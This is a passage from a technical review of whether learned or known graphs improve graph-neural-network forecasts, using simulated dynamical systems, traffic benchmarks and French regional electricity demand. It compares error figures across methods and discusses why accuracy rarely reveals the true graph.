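The simulations' design suggests why free weights helped. For the oscillators, genes and neurons, the simulator divides the neighbours' total influence by their number, as row normalisation does. The true graph contains only zeros and ones, and NOGI adds up the neighbours' contributions without dividing. So the version with the true graph had the right edges but probably the wrong weights, while the learned weights could make up for the missing division. They may also have compensated for differences between nodes, such as each oscillator's natural frequency, which the shared neural network is not given.

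The springs have no such division, and which graph forecasts them better depends on the measure of error. The learned graph had the smaller root mean squared error, but the true graph had less than half the learned graph's mean absolute error. With the true graph, most errors must have been tiny and a few very large. The large ones may have occurred when particles bounced off the walls of their box, which no graph of springs can predict.

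MTGNN is a clearer case of a wrong graph that forecasts well. It had the lowest root mean squared error of all the methods for gene regulation, although its graph was no better than chance at separating true edges from absent ones. In this system, every gene starts at a value between 1 and 2, and its neighbours affect it through the average of x/(1 + x), where x is a neighbour's value. At the start, that average is between 0.50 and 0.67 for any set of neighbours, so the wrong neighbours are almost as informative as the right ones. In the other three systems, MTGNN's errors were 7 to 230 times NOGI's.

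On gene regulation, the version without a graph had the largest errors of the four in the table, even though MTGNN did so well with a nearly random graph. Differences in the methods' designs therefore matter at least as much there as the edges do. Comparing versions of one method is more informative than comparing methods, and NOGI forecast better with either graph than without one in all four systems.

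These tests do little to expose a wrong graph. The simulated data contain no noise, and Sun and colleagues divided the one-step samples at random into training and test sets. A test step can therefore come from the middle of a history whose earlier and later steps are in the training set. For the springs, all the samples came from one history. The test states thus lie in directions that the training data cover, and in that case different graphs can give similar forecasts.

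Recovering the graph and predicting well can also conflict when a system is observed less often. Influence may then cross several real edges between observations, and a single-step model needs extra edges to represent it. When Sun and colleagues kept only every 50th observation of the springs, a single-step version of their method recovered the graph with a precision–recall score of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the continuous version. With all the observations, both recovered it perfectly. The extra edges are mistakes for someone studying how the springs are connected, but they may well be useful to a forecaster who needs only the next observation.

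Recovering the true graph also requires a way to choose the penalty without knowing that graph. Sun and colleagues tried selecting the penalty for which fits from different random starts agreed best on the strongest edges. In the four simulated systems and one simulated brain-imaging dataset, this gave a graph about as accurate as the best penalty would have. But in the neuron system, one penalty produced edges that were fairly consistent across fits and almost all wrong.

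### Do the benchmarks need a graph?

If neighbours add little information in a dataset, learned, known and random graphs will all forecast about equally well on it, and we can't conclude anything about graphs in general from the comparison. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) examined nine datasets commonly used to test graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes. In all nine, a node's correlation with its own past was stronger than its correlation with its neighbours' past. After they allowed for the node's own value at the same lag, the correlation with neighbours was small, though it persisted for many lags in the traffic data.

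They then fitted a separate linear model to each node and tuned these models more carefully than earlier studies had, adding seasonal terms where they applied. For weekly chickenpox cases, the linear models had a mean squared error of 0.728, compared with 0.779 for the best graph network without linear corrections. For visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages, the linear models had an error of 0.470, compared with 0.431 for the best graph network. Graph networks still did much better on a small set of bicycle deliveries, but that record is too short to show much about how the nodes depend on each other.

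The chickenpox comparison uses week-to-week changes in the counts, which is how the standard software library supplies the data. Using changes removes much of the slow movement, and Martin and colleagues found that the nodes' own past and their neighbours' past were both more informative in the original counts. A graph can therefore seem unnecessary partly because of how the data were prepared.

On the traffic data, the graph networks were still clearly more accurate than the linear models. The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over twelve steps, or one hour. Graph WaveNet and D²STGNN are graph networks, while STID is a neural network that receives the sensor's identity as an input but exchanges no information between sensors.

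| Dataset | Linear model with time of day | Graph WaveNet | STID | D²STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| PEMS03 | 17.08 | 14.59 | 15.33 | 14.63 |
| PEMS04 | 22.01 | 18.80 | 18.35 | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 24.52 | 20.44 | 19.61 | 19.49 |
| PEMS08 | 17.90 | 14.67 | 14.21 | 14.10 |

Martin and colleagues put the gap between linear models and graph networks at 15% to 35%. Most of it probably does not come from the graph, because STID closes nearly all of it without one. Comparing STID with D²STGNN is fairer, because both use the time of day and the day of the week. STID's error is higher than D²STGNN's by 8% on METR-LA, 5% on PEMS03, 3% on PEMS-BAY and less than 1% on the other three datasets. On those three, even a perfect map of the roads may add little, and a wrong one would be hard to detect from the forecasts.

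A small gain can also mean that the model uses the graph badly. Martin and colleagues simulated a network autoregression with 50 nodes and 500 dates and gave eleven graph networks the true graph. The networks captured less of the neighbours' contribution when the nodes' own-lag coefficients or the link weights varied more. Giving one network separate settings for each node solved the problem with the own-lag coefficients but did not help with the link weights. The pooled linear models have the same weakness.

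When neighbours' influence took several steps to arrive, networks that mixed a node's own value with its neighbours' values mostly did worse than separate linear models, while networks that kept them apart did better. The pooled model keeps them apart by giving the node's own lagged value a separate coefficient, β₂.

### Changing only the graph in electricity forecasts

A cleaner test changes only the graph. Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *GraphToolbox*, using electricity demand in the 12 regions of mainland France. They trained each of ten kinds of graph network twice, once with a graph that links regions with similar demand curves and once with no links between regions. Each model forecast the 48 half-hours of the next day throughout 2019, and they measured the error of the national total.

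The root mean squared error averaged 951 megawatts with the graph and 984 without it, a reduction of about 3%. The graph lowered the error for eight of the ten networks and raised it for two. Retraining one network from five random starts gave errors with a standard deviation of 31 megawatts. If all the networks vary this much, and independently, the average difference has a standard error of about 14 megawatts, so the 33-megawatt reduction is probably real but small.

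The test shows that information from other regions improves the forecast a little. It gives little evidence about whether the graph has the right edges, because the graph links every pair of regions except one. A better test of the edges would compare this graph with a random one of the same density.

Campagne and colleagues also let an automatic search choose the graph and other settings for three of the networks, using forecasts for 2018. It chose a graph of nearby regions for one network, a graph based on how demand responds to temperature for another, and no links for the third. With the chosen settings, two of the networks forecast 2019 better than with the standard settings, and one did slightly worse. The three searches should have agreed on a graph if forecast accuracy could identify the true one. Their disagreement suggests that several graphs work about equally well, although the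 other settings also changed.

One reason is that a region's forecast depends far more on its own data than on its neighbours'. In a network trained on the graph of nearby regions, Campagne and colleagues replaced one region's inputs with their yearly average and measured how much the forecasts changed. Replacing a region's own inputs changed its forecast by an average of 662 megawatts. Replacing a direct neighbour's inputs changed it by 27 to 146, and replacing those of a region two edges away changed it by about 10.

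XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that uses no graph, also did well, with an error of 805 megawatts when Campagne and colleagues fitted it to all the regions together. The best single graph network had an error of 881 megawatts, but the difference was not statistically significant. For demand minus wind and solar production, the best graph network did better, with an error of 1,324 megawatts against 1,757 for XGBoost. But separate neural networks for each region, also without a graph, had an error of 1,473 megawatts. Campagne and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with and without links for this task, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the graph.

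In graph neural networks, as in linear models, much of the graph's apparent benefit comes from sharing coefficients across nodes. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) compares graph networks with separate networks for each node, a shared network that ignores neighbours, and the same graph network without edges. On British low-voltage feeders with less than a week of history, sharing alone closed about two thirds of the gap between well-regularised separate networks and graph networks.
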